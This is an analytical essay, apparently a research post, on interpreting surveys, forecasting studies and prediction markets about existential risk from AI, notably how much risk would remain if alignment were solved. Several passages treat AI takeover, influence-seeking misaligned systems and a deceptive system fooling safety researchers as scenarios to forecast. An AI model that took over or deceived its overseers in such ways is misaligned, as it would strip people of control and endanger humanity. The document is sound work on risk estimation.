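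Even the stipulated figure is only an approximation for a funder, because a grant pays for attempts at a solution and doesn't guarantee one. The relevant quantity is P(D | do(F)), where F is the grant. Suppose a grant raises the chance of a solution in the careless world from 30% to 40% and has no effect in the careful one. It adds a solution in seven futures out of 100 and cuts the risk in each from 45% to 25%, so the total risk falls by 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying the seven extra solutions by the stipulated difference gives 1.2 points, and using the learned difference gives 1.9. In the futures where the grant adds a solution, the remaining risk is 25%, well above both respondents' answers, because all of those futures are in the careless world.

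Funders have an advantage over forecasters because they control their own grants. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, Hanson suggested that an aid agency could use conditional markets to compare projects, for instance by predicting how much a water purification scheme would reduce deaths in a region. If the agency tended to choose regions with competent officials, deaths might fall there anyway, and the market would overstate the scheme's effect. The agency could remove that bias by choosing some projects by lottery and cancelling the bets on all the others. A funder of alignment research could do the same with its grants if it asked about a result it could observe within a few years.

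## A survey whose respondents explained their readings

Survey respondents rarely explain what they took a question to mean, but some did in a survey that Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran in May 2021. He sent two questions about existential risk from AI, with a box for comments and objections, to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Of these, 44 answered. His post *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* gives the averages and links to an anonymized spreadsheet of the answers and comments. The comments are probably the best direct evidence of how specialists read wording of this kind.

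Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI passed it on to colleagues who had worked on long-term AI topics. He had meant to ask only technical safety researchers a single question, but he included strategy and forecasting researchers at Rohin Shah's suggestion and added a second question at Carl Shulman's.

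### The two questions and their notes

Both questions ask for the chance that the future's value "will be drastically less than it could have been" for a particular reason:

- Question 1, the research question, gives the reason as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- Question 2, the misalignment question, gives it as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

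Both questions are attributions rather than true conditionals, since neither contains "if alignment is solved" or any other condition. The research question is closer to residual risk, because respondents have to imagine a world with far more research and judge what would still go wrong there.

In Note A, one of three notes that came with the questions, Bensinger defines technical safety research as good work on getting highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. This aim is broader than intent alignment, whereas the misalignment question covers only whether the systems do what the people deploying them want. If a dictator's obedient AI ruined the future, the misalignment question would exclude that loss, but a respondent could still count it under the research question because better research would have produced a system that refused.

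Note B explains what "enough" means. Respondents should compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world where civilisation puts a huge effort into technical safety. Bensinger's example is a world with whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), where ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers could work for 200 subjective years well before anyone builds AGI. The technology somehow changes nothing else. He rules out a comparison with a world where God hands over a perfect program.

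The condition stipulates only that the ten thousand researchers work on the problem, and they might fail. Somebody who believes that alignment is impossible could put misalignment at 90% and still give a very low answer to the research question, because in their view no amount of research would have helped. Note C similarly says that a respondent might answer lower on research than on misalignment if they expect serious misalignment risk to remain even after an effort on that scale.

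The notes changed how some readers interpreted and answered the questions. A few days before releasing the results, Bensinger invited people to guess them in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. One reader found it odd, without the note, that the research question attributed a catastrophe to too little research when better world governance could also prevent one. Another agreed and said the note had "completely changed" their interpretation and the answer they would give. A third, who saw the post on another forum, had settled on 2.5% before reading Note B and then moved to 4%. This reader also doubted that the ten thousand would stick to technical work, expecting them to notice soon that the biggest remaining problems lay elsewhere and to find ways to do moral philosophy and AI governance while making it look technical.

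### The answers

The median answers were 20% for research and 30% for misalignment, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on each question. One person answered with ranges, 10% to 50% for research and 10% to 90% for misalignment.

In a count made for this report from the spreadsheet, 29 of the other 43 respondents gave misalignment the higher probability, nine gave the same figure for both questions, and five gave research the higher probability. The two answers were within five percentage points of each other for 25 people. Twelve people put misalignment at least 20 points higher, and they account for most of the ten-point difference between the means. One of them answered 20% for research and 90% for misalignment.

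A respondent who gives the same figure twice doesn't necessarily expect research to remove all misalignment risk. One of the nine admitted not thinking too hard about how the questions differed.

Bensinger also used the results to check a prediction he had made in 2017. He had expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations to assign a probability above 10% to the future permanently losing much of its value because researchers failed to solve some technical safety problem. That claim is close to the research question, on which only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a probability above 10%. He thinks opinion in the field had probably shifted, but he also counts the result against his prediction.

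The choice of threshold mattered a lot. Five of the other eight respondents answered exactly 10%, so a threshold of "at least 10%" would have given 16 of 19, or 84%. The two claims also differ in substance, because the 2017 claim covers the loss that would result if researchers made an enormous effort and still failed, and the research question does not. Bensinger calls the claims reasonably close, which is fair for someone who thinks that enough research would probably succeed, but someone who doubts that alignment can be solved at all would give them very different probabilities.

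### What the gap between the questions measures

It is tempting to treat the ten points between the two questions as the risk that would remain after enough technical research. Write M for a future ruined by misalignment, and R for a ruined future that the huge research effort would have saved. Then:

P(M) − P(R) = P(M and not R) − P(R and not M)

The first term on the right is the risk of misalignment that the effort would not have prevented. The second covers losses from other causes that it would have prevented, for instance if the researchers also found a way to keep the peace. Because the second term can't be negative, the gap can't be larger than the first term. A respondent who rates misalignment ten percentage points higher, and who reads both questions as Bensinger intended, must therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that misalignment ruins the future despite the effort.

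This is only a lower bound, and it can be far below the total risk that remains. If takeover is the only kind of misalignment that the invented forecaster with 100 futures worries about, she answers 7% on research and 14% on misalignment. The seven-point gap is the correct figure for takeovers that research would not stop, but it leaves out war, misuse and other catastrophes. It is therefore well below both the 17% that remains after the effort and her residual risk of 15%, and a reader could not work out either of those figures from her two survey answers.

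The gap can also combine the risk that remains after alignment is solved with the chance that it can't be solved. One MIRI respondent answered 26% for research and 66% for misalignment, and gave three possible reasons for the difference. First, the developer of the first transformative AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Second, alignment might always make systems less capable, so that competition leads to disaster. Third, solving alignment might be impossible. The first reason describes a risk that remains once a method is known, and so does the second if a method that reduces capability counts as a solution. If the third is right, there is no case in which alignment is solved. The respondent did not say how much each reason contributed to the 40-point difference, so the residual risk can't be calculated from the answers.

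Comparing the medians can also mislead. The medians of the two questions are ten points apart, but the median gap between a respondent's own two answers is only five points. This mismatch can't occur with means, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences.

### How respondents read the research question

Respondents disagreed about whether research has failed if a safety method is known but developers don't use it. Two did not count this as a failure of research. One of them, who answered 10% for research and 12% for misalignment, explained the small difference by saying that people who build AGI might not follow the research. The other, who answered 20% and 50%, considered work on deployment very important but took "technical" research to exclude it. A third respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, did count cases where some people do enough research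 but others don't know about it, don't care, or apply it wrongly.

A respondent from OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, described two versions of Bensinger's thought experiment. In one, the ten thousand researchers spend 200 years building the first AGI themselves. In the other, they spend 200 years on research and then hand a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. The respondent assumed the blueprint version, and would have given about 30% on research if the researchers were also the builders. The answer is higher in that case because the question asks how often our future turns out drastically worse than the imagined world's, and this happens more often when the imagined world is safer.

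Some respondents thought research would fix much more than alignment. One, who answered 10% for research and 5% for misalignment, argued that a truly massive effort might also solve coordination failures, and mentioned nuclear war, climate change and resistance to authoritarianism. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to AI problems other than alignment that have technical solutions. For both, subtracting the research answer from the misalignment answer gives a negative number. A remaining risk can't be negative, but the formula gives this result when research prevents enough losses unrelated to misalignment.

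Two respondents struggled to hold the rest of the world fixed, as instructed in Note B. One, who answered 20% to both questions, thought that a world with a tremendous technical effort would also put far more effort into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to handle this confounder. The other, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project must be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this slack would remove most of the existential risk from AI. This respondent treated the effort as evidence about the civilisation, which makes it a learned condition. Bensinger had told respondents that nothing else changes, so even an explicit instruction may not keep everyone on the stipulated reading.

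Respondents also imagined efforts of different size and scope. One who answered 50% and 70% imagined alignment research going "much better" than it does now, but not an ideal effort by all of civilisation. Another, who answered 60% and 80%, might have given a higher figure for research if "technical" included philosophy and social science. The respondent with the widest gap, between 20% and 90%, considered technical research necessary but thought humanity would also need a major effort on a much wider range of problems.

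### How respondents read the misalignment question

Respondents had just as much trouble with the phrase "what the people deploying them wanted/intended". A MIRI respondent asked whether it means people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection. Another person, who gave 15% for research and 50% for misalignment, included futures in which human preferences are so incoherent that an AI can only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy the result, but doubted that this was a central example of what the question was meant to cover. The respondent who wondered about including philosophy also asked whether to compare a world where AI does what its deployers wanted with the default course of events or with a world that makes a serious effort to solve alignment, and chose the default.

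Three respondents said what their answer to the misalignment question would be on another reading. Together with the OpenAI respondent, they make four people who put a number on the effect of interpretation:

| Question | Reading used | Answer | Alternative reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers hand over a blueprint, which builders may ignore | 15% | Researchers build the first AGI themselves | About 30% |
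| Misalignment | AI does things that are bad for the future's overall value | 56% | AI fails to do what its deployers intended, taken literally | About 38% |
| Misalignment | Includes futures where AI never becomes advanced enough | 50% | The most plausible narrow reading | About 15% |
| Misalignment | Careless deployers still did not intend everyone to die | 96% | Deaths that follow from not caring don't count as unintended | About 85% |

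The person who moved from 56% to 38% noted that deployers may want things that are bad for the world, in which case a disobedient AI could be better. The move from 50% to 15% involves worlds without powerful AI. A near-perfect future may require advanced systems that do what people want, so a civilisation that never builds them would fall short. Strictly speaking, one could blame that loss on AI systems not doing what people wanted. The respondent called such cases somewhat vacuous, because the systems are too weak to help, and "misaligned" is the wrong word for them.

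All four changes are larger than the ten points between the survey's two medians. The largest narrows the gap between that respondent's answers on misalignment and research from 40 points to five. The smallest, from 96% to 85%, still raises the chance of escaping that kind of loss from 4% to 15%. These people probably mentioned the ambiguity because it mattered to their answers, so the typical respondent's answers might change much less.

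Readers also interpreted the catastrophe differently. The respondent who gave two answers of 20% found "drastically less" confusing, because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been better still or the destruction of the world. They chose a figure between the two readings, and would have answered lower if only destruction counted. Bensinger had not defined "drastically" numerically. In a later discussion he said that losing a tenth of the future's potential would qualify, while other readers thought the term meant losing most of it.

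### Who answered, and who explained

About 38% of the roughly 117 people who received the survey answered it, and their views on AI risk may have affected whether they did. The number of recipients is approximate because someone at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel with 85 members and estimated how many of them belonged to the group it was meant for. Bensinger adds that some respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he works at MIRI or that he considers the risk high.

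MIRI staff were about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were not greatly overrepresented. But the five who named MIRI gave average answers of 70% for research and 80% for misalignment. Without them, the means fall to about 25% and 35%. The means therefore depend noticeably on who took part, though the average gap stays at ten points. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI.

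Many respondents described their numbers as unstable. One rounded to the nearest three percentage points, but thought that a few more hours of reflection or a change of mood could easily move the answer by tens of points. Another had spent about three minutes on the question. One exception was a respondent from OpenAI, who relied on estimates from years of thinking about similar questions. Those estimates had barely changed in the past two years.

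The comments come disproportionately from people who think the risk is high. Bensinger noticed this but didn't know the reason. He quotes substantive comments from 13 of the 18 respondents who answered at least 50% to either question, but from only 6 of the 25 who answered below 50% to both. The survey therefore can't show what share of specialists holds each reading, and it reveals less about how optimists understood the questions. It does show that each of these readings occurs among people who work on AI risk.

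Respondents who left no comment may have misread the questions in ways that nobody can detect. One reader of the results thought some answers looked too high, and wondered whether those respondents had given the chance of losing the future's value if research is insufficient, or if AI is misaligned. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance that research falls short, and a 90% chance that this ruins the future if it happens, should answer 45% to the research question. On the mistaken reading, they would answer 90%. Another commenter replied that at least one person in the field does hold probabilities that high for the questions as asked. Both could be right about different respondents, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone which reading each respondent used.

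Rohin Shah, who had given feedback on the phrasing, reviewed the results in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152*. He recommended reading the exact questions because the answers could be quite sensitive to wording, and asked people not to cite the survey as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". He was also cautious because respondents to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) disagreed widely about which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely.

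Four years later, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) described Bensinger's survey as a more nuanced alternative to asking people for their p(doom), a single probability of AI catastrophe. The post reprints both questions but leaves out Notes A to C, so anyone who answers the research question from that version has to guess what "enough" research means.

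## Reading other surveys, tournaments and prediction markets

None of the best-known surveys from 2020 to 2023 asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is if alignment is solved. One forecasting study and a few prediction markets have questions closer to this one, but they replace "solved" with something a judge can check, such as a company's announcement or a poll of safety researchers.

### The largest survey

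The research group AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version has no deadline, another covers the next hundred years, and the third counts only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

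None of the versions is conditional on alignment having been solved. The general question, with or without the deadline, is about total risk, while the control version is about risk caused by people's inability to control AI. Subtracting the control median (10%) from the general median (5%) gives minus 5%, so this subtraction can't show how much risk would remain if people could control AI.

Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so nobody should think extinction from it is more likely than extinction from AI in general. The median for loss of control can still be higher because different people answered each version, and naming a specific cause may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

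The outcome also leaves out part of what other surveys count. If one human dictator ruled the world forever with the help of obedient AI, it is unclear whether the human *species* would count as disempowered. A respondent who thinks it would not would exclude this scenario, which is one of the main dangers that could remain after alignment is solved.

Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If a future edition of the survey added "if alignment is solved", many respondents would have to decide on the spot what it meant. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people explain how they understand them as they answer, and this would be a good way to find out how people read the clause.

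### Dividing the blame for a catastrophe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various scenarios were to be the one that happened. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 people answered. Besides "other scenarios", they could choose from:

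- Superintelligence: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train several systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
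- War: people cause the catastrophe through deliberate acts of war, but it would not have happened without developments in AI.
- Misuse: people intentionally misuse AI in some other way.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The median combined probability for the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control was 50%, although the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. The medians in Bensinger's survey have the same kind of mismatch.

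The 50% is a share of causes, and doesn't mean that solving alignment would remove half the risk. It also doesn't fully separate alignment failures from everything else, because some respondents who chose "other" described variations on the takeover scenarios. And if "solved" means only that somebody has a method, all three takeover scenarios can still happen.

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe blurs the split further. It covers any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented then destroys civilisation. The researchers meant to include such cases, but admitted that respondents may not have realised this. For respondents who did realise it, the "war" share includes risk that aligned AI could remove.

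A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* tried to derive priorities from the shares by matching each scenario to a field of work. He concluded that improving cooperation was about half as important as the harder part of alignment research. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field of work corresponds to just one scenario. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misalignment less likely. The reader answered that broad comparisons take little effort and that uncertainty alone is no reason to discard a survey. He has a point about uncertainty, but the mismatch between fields and scenarios is a more serious problem, because it would remain even if respondents were perfectly confident in their answers.

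Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### With and without the alignment community

Another online exercise in 2020 asked for the probability that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, and for the same probability if the existing community of alignment researchers did no further work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered 53% and 93%.

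The 93% is conditional on the community stopping work, not on its work failing. The 53% is his estimate of the overall risk, which includes futures where the community continues and fails, as well as any where it succeeds and a catastrophe happens anyway.

A commenter calculated that the two answers imply 93 futures in 100 would end in catastrophe without the community, and that its work prevents catastrophe in 40 of them. The commenter read this as a 43% chance that the community solves the problem when nobody else would have. This seemed far too high to the commenter next to the 7% chance that things go well for any other reason, such as developers solving the problem themselves or the worry being mistaken. The commenter argued that people who build AI have to make it do roughly what they want, even if they have never thought about existential risk.

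The arithmetic equates preventing a catastrophe with solving alignment, so it assumes that the residual risk is zero. If a solution still left a 30% chance of catastrophe in those 93 futures, the community would have to find one in about 57 of them to save 40, which is 61% instead of 43%. If the community also prevented some catastrophes in other ways, such as persuading companies to be careful, it would need a solution in fewer futures. Kokotajlo's two answers are compatible with all of these possibilities, so they determine neither his P(S) nor his residual risk.

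His reply suggests that persuasion played a part. He had answered quickly, but on reflection he stood by the 7%, because he expected other people to put in less effort and take the problem less seriously. He was less sure about the 53%. He was optimistic partly because members of the community worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he thought their presence had led the companies to take safety "mildly seriously".

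Another respondent had answered for a world in which nobody cared about safety. After the discussion, this person noticed the mistake and lowered the estimate.

### A forecast about aligned AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about residual risk in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of which future events would most change people's minds about AI. The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions) and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then made careful forecasts on a shortlist of these questions, though each expert answered only part of the shortlist.

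For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. "Extinction" here means that AI causes the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This definition excludes dictatorship and any takeover that most people survive.

One question on the shortlist is about alignment, but it asks about failure. It resolves positively if "aligned AGI does not exist" by 2070, meaning that no AI system has met all of these conditions:

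- Knowledge: it scores at least 75% in every subject of a 57-subject test, and 90% on average.
- Programming: it solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding test with its first answer.
- Alignment tests: a panel of experts judges that it does well on the best alignment tests available.
- Expert belief: in a survey of leading AI safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that it is truly aligned and not just pretending, and fewer than 10% of them are less than 50% confident.

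The opposite of this event, "an aligned AGI exists", is a weak form of "alignment is solved". One aligned system is enough, even if it belongs to a minor developer while the leader's systems are misaligned, and even if nobody knows whether the same training would work again. The conditions also don't specify whose wishes the system follows. Every route to catastrophe that remains when somebody merely has a method for alignment therefore remains here too, including a careless rival, misuse and war.

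The question's condition depends on what researchers believe as well as on the system itself. If ten out of 100 safety researchers thought a perfectly aligned system was probably deceptive, it would not count as aligned. A deceptive system would count as aligned if it passed the tests and fooled nearly all of the researchers.

The results were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered this question | 6 | 8 |
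| Average risk of extinction from AI | 17% | 0.25% |
| Chance of no aligned AGI by 2070 | 46% | 34% |
| Effect of no aligned AGI on the risk | × 1.5 | × 0.8 |
| Implied risk without aligned AGI | about 25% | about 0.2% |
| Implied risk with aligned AGI | about 10% | about 0.28% |

Participants did not directly estimate the risk in a world with aligned AGI, so the figures in the last row come from splitting the overall risk by whether aligned AGI exists and solving for the risk if it does. They are rough because group averages need not be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities should be. The 17% is also an average over all the experts, including those who did not answer this question.

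The experts' 10% is the study's closest figure to a residual risk. It applies to a world in which at least one system has convinced the researchers. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit participants to causal relationships, so participants could treat the condition as evidence about what else is true in that world. Part of the reduction may therefore reflect more careful developers.

Some of the gap between 25% and 10% also follows from the definitions. If a misaligned system killed everyone in 2050, before anyone had built an aligned one, that future would count as one without aligned AGI by 2070, even if researchers would otherwise have succeeded in 2060.

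The superforecasters, by contrast, thought extinction slightly more likely if aligned AGI existed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these forecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. In the earlier example, the same kind of inference raised an invented forecaster's residual risk from 11% to 16%. "No aligned AGI" covers worlds with no AGI, worlds with misaligned AGI, and worlds where an aligned system fails to convince enough researchers. The two groups may have disagreed mainly about how likely each kind of world is.

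### How much the answer would matter

The study ranks questions by how much their answers would tell people about extinction. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A question's score is the fraction of this uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average. For the condition S, it is:

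1 − [P(S) × H(P(D | S)) + P(not S) × H(P(D | not S))] / H(P(D))

The invented forecaster from the first section gives a 40% chance that alignment is solved. She puts the risk at 15% if it is solved and 30% if it isn't. Her score is only 2.8%, although a solution would halve her estimate of the risk. So a low score doesn't mean that a respondent thinks alignment is unimportant.

The experts' mean score for the aligned AGI question was 14.7%, the highest of any question they answered, compared with 0.37% for the superforecasters. A single person with the experts' average views, with risks of about 25% and 10%, would score only about 5%, so at least some experts must see a much larger difference between the two worlds than the averages suggest. But with so few participants, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant within either group.

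In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named events directly related to alignment as the best warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues think the two groups may differ over how hard the problem is. In another of the institute's projects, sceptics of AI risk tended to see alignment as a technical problem much like others that people have solved, and to expect workable solutions when they are needed. Someone with that view would not be very surprised to hear that alignment had been solved.

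The study recruited experts who were already worried about AI and superforecasters who were sceptical, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement came from forecasting skill, training or prior opinion. Participants also found conditional forecasts difficult. Some first gave answers that implied a higher probability of extinction and the event in question both happening than of extinction happening at all, which is impossible.

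### Other questions about alignment in the study

Several of the 75 questions describe other ways for alignment to go well or badly. One, which did not make the shortlist, is about a "great technical alignment feat" by 2027 and can resolve positively in two ways. First, a panel of alignment researchers could agree that some method has no substantial alignment problems and that they would expect none if developers scaled it up. This is close to "method known", although the system that demonstrates the method only has to match the best results of 2023 on one of three tests. Second, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah could judge that his field had done better than expected, in the top fifth of outcomes. Understanding what happens inside AI systems may help to align them, but it doesn't mean that they are aligned.

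One question that did make the shortlist combines difficulty with politics. It covers the years around when total spending on AI computing power reaches a trillion dollars. It resolves positively if most of a panel strongly agrees that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous, while the US Congress gives AI safety far less attention than it gave the pandemic in 2021. The experts gave this a 19% chance, and on average a positive resolution would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 4.2. The superforecasters gave it a 38% chance, with a multiplier of only 1.3. Since both parts have to be true, the multiplier doesn't show how much of the extra risk comes from the technical problem and how much from political neglect.

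Another question depends on what the heads of safety teams would say in 2030 if asked how likely extinction would be within 20 years if somebody trained human-level AI that day with existing techniques. It resolves positively if their median answer is above 50%. If alignment is still unsolved in 2030, they would be estimating something close to P(D | not S). If it has been solved by then, "existing techniques" would include the solution, and they would be estimating something close to the residual risk.

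### What market rules count as solved

A prediction market needs a rule for deciding who gets paid. Nobody can directly observe whether alignment is solved, so question writers choose an observable event instead.

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. Users of Manifold and Metaculus, another forecasting site, have since been forecasting whether OpenAI will announce success by 30 June 2027. Under the rules, which McCaslin and colleagues reprint, the question resolves "yes" if OpenAI publishes a blog post, press release or technical paper declaring that it has met the goal or stating "very high confidence" that it has solved those challenges.

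OpenAI's own standard was higher, because it counted convincing the machine learning and safety community as part of solving the problem. The rules quote that standard but don't require anyone outside the company to be convinced, or anyone at all to use the solution. The announcement fits "method known" if it is correct. Otherwise it fits none of the readings.

Suppose the invented forecaster thinks such an announcement would have a 60% chance of being correct. Her risk estimate after hearing it would be 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30%, or 21%, instead of the 15% she gives for an actual solution. It could be higher if a mistaken announcement encouraged companies to release dangerous systems.

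The question could also resolve No even if alignment is solved, because another company might solve it, or OpenAI might solve it and not announce it. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the goal in 2024, so a low price on this question may reflect the company's plans as much as the difficulty of alignment.

The two questions from the study that come closest to "solved" can go wrong in similar ways:

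| Question | How it could miss a real solution | How it could count a false one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a solution by June 2027 | Another developer finds it, or OpenAI doesn't publish | OpenAI is overconfident |
| Aligned AGI exists by 2070 | A tenth of safety researchers still have doubts | A deceptive system fools the researchers |
| Great technical feat by 2027 | It comes later, or the panel is too cautious | Interpretability does well but systems remain unsafe |

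The superforecasters also rated how informative the OpenAI announcement would be about extinction. It scored 0.28%, the highest of ten popular questions from forecasting sites but lower than most of the questions from the interviews. The score alone can't show whether the superforecasters thought an announcement was unlikely or expected to learn little from one.

A question could instead be about how difficult a company thinks alignment is. Anthropic, for example, might become optimistic about the technical problem while still worrying that people will misuse aligned systems or that rivals will skip the method. A "yes" would then be compatible with high residual risk, and would still be only one company's opinion.

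Other questions assume a good outcome and ask for the reason. If a market asks why AGI turned out okay, and one possible answer is that researchers solved alignment, the price of that answer estimates the probability of a solution given a good outcome. The residual risk depends on the reverse, the probability of a good outcome given a solution. Of the invented forecaster's 76 futures without a catastrophe, 34 contain a solution, so she puts the chance that alignment was solved, given a good outcome, at 45%. She puts the chance of a good outcome if alignment is solved at 34 out of 40, or 85%. The market price would be lower than 45% if she thought some of those 34 futures would have gone well anyway, since alignment would not be the reason in those cases.

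Similarly, one question on a forecasting site is whether experts in 2050 will agree that people in the 2020s were right to worry about AI. If AI caused human extinction before then, the worry would have been justified, but the question could not resolve "yes" because no experts would be left to agree.

A conditional market could in principle estimate the residual risk directly. After their study, McCaslin and colleagues posted markets on Manifold about whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100, given various earlier events. These events include AI shutting many people out of voting or their bank accounts, and developers having to shut down a system that seeks power. None of the markets is conditional on the existence of an aligned AGI. Even if one were, traders would have little reason to bet on extinction, because they would almost certainly not be alive to collect their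 winnings.

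## Reading individual researchers' risk breakdowns

One person's estimates should be consistent with each other, which survey averages need not be, so an individual's breakdown may help a reader estimate the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. Researchers usually divide the future by what goes wrong, such as takeover or war, and not by whether alignment is solved. To calculate the remaining risk, the reader has to list mutually exclusive outcomes, remove those a solution would prevent, and divide the total probability of the remaining catastrophes by the total probability of all remaining outcomes. The result is often a number the researcher would not recognise as their own estimate.

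### Christiano's 46%

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reprints his breakdown. As 100 futures, it looks like this:

| What happens | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15 |
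| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7 |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9 |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15 |
| None of these | 54 |

The fourth row includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology changes very fast.

Suppose that a solution rules out every takeover. Without the first two rows, 78 futures are left, and 24 of them are ruined:

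(9 + 15) / 78 ≈ 31%

Now suppose that "solved" covers only the systems humans build, so that later ones may still take over. Only the first row goes, which leaves 85 futures:

(7 + 9 + 15) / 85 ≈ 36%

The result here depends more on which catastrophe D refers to than on which takeovers are excluded. If D is the death of most people, only the third row counts in the first calculation, and the answer falls from 31% to 12%. The second calculation gives a range of 11% to 19%, because Christiano expects takeover to kill most people in 11 futures, but his figures don't show how many of those takeovers come from the later systems.

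Neither 31% nor 36% is Christiano's estimate of the risk given that alignment is solved, and his breakdown doesn't contain one. The 31% is the risk given that no takeover happens. People could avoid takeover without solving alignment, for instance by keeping misaligned systems under close guard, or because no misaligned system ever gets a good opportunity. If "solved" means that all powerful systems are aligned, the residual risk depends on how many of the 78 futures contain a solution:

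| Futures with a solution | Lowest possible residual risk | Highest possible residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 48% |
| 60 | 10% | 40% |
| 70 | 23% | 34% |
| 78 | 31% | 31% |

If alignment is solved in 50 of the futures without a takeover, the 24 ruined futures could all be among those 50, or they could all be among the 28 in which people escape takeover without a solution. If "solved" means only that somebody has a method, some futures with a takeover also belong in the calculation, so even these ranges are wrong.

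The residual risk could be above or below 31%. One reader of Christiano's numbers thought the fourth row looked like a neglected chance to reduce risk. Another replied that those failures are probably harder to influence than takeover, because they come later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. If that labour is aligned, it might lower the risk by helping people avoid dystopias and rash commitments, or raise it by helping a dictator set up a dystopia.

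Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, so the difference between 31% and 36% is well within his own variation. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build was related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. Both calculations subtract this 15% from the probability of catastrophe, so the result depends on his other guesses, which he described as those of someone who had thought about the matter a bit in passing.

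### A breakdown that mentions solving alignment

One commenter answered Christiano with a breakdown that does include the event "solve alignment". The commenter gives it a 60% chance of happening before "take over the world", if either happens. The commenter also gives misuse of AI a 10% chance of being an existential catastrophe, and assigns 33% to futures that don't fit any of these categories. The resulting totals are 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any known kind, 36% for a good outcome and 33% for the unknown.

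The commenter didn't show the arithmetic, but the totals follow if you first subtract the unknown futures, which leaves 67. Misuse ruins about seven of those. A takeover happens in 24 of the remaining 60, and the other 36 go well.

The method used on Christiano's numbers would remove the takeover futures, leaving 43, of which misuse ruins 7, or about 16%. But the commenter's risk given a solution is 10%, because alignment wins the race in 60% of the 67 known futures, or about 40, and misuse ruins a tenth of those. The first figure is higher because it includes all seven misuse futures. In nearly three of them, takeover would have happened if misuse had not come first, so those futures contain no solution. This calculation assumes that misuse is equally likely whichever side would have won the race.

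If alignment is also solved in 60% of the unknown third of futures, there are about 60 solved futures in all, of which four to 24 could be ruined, so the residual risk is between 7% and 40%. Treating this as a race also assumes that the winner determines the outcome. If a careless developer could cause a takeover after somebody else has solved alignment, as on the "method known" reading, the 10% is too low. The commenter acknowledged that the odds might depend quite sensitively on decisions about deployment.

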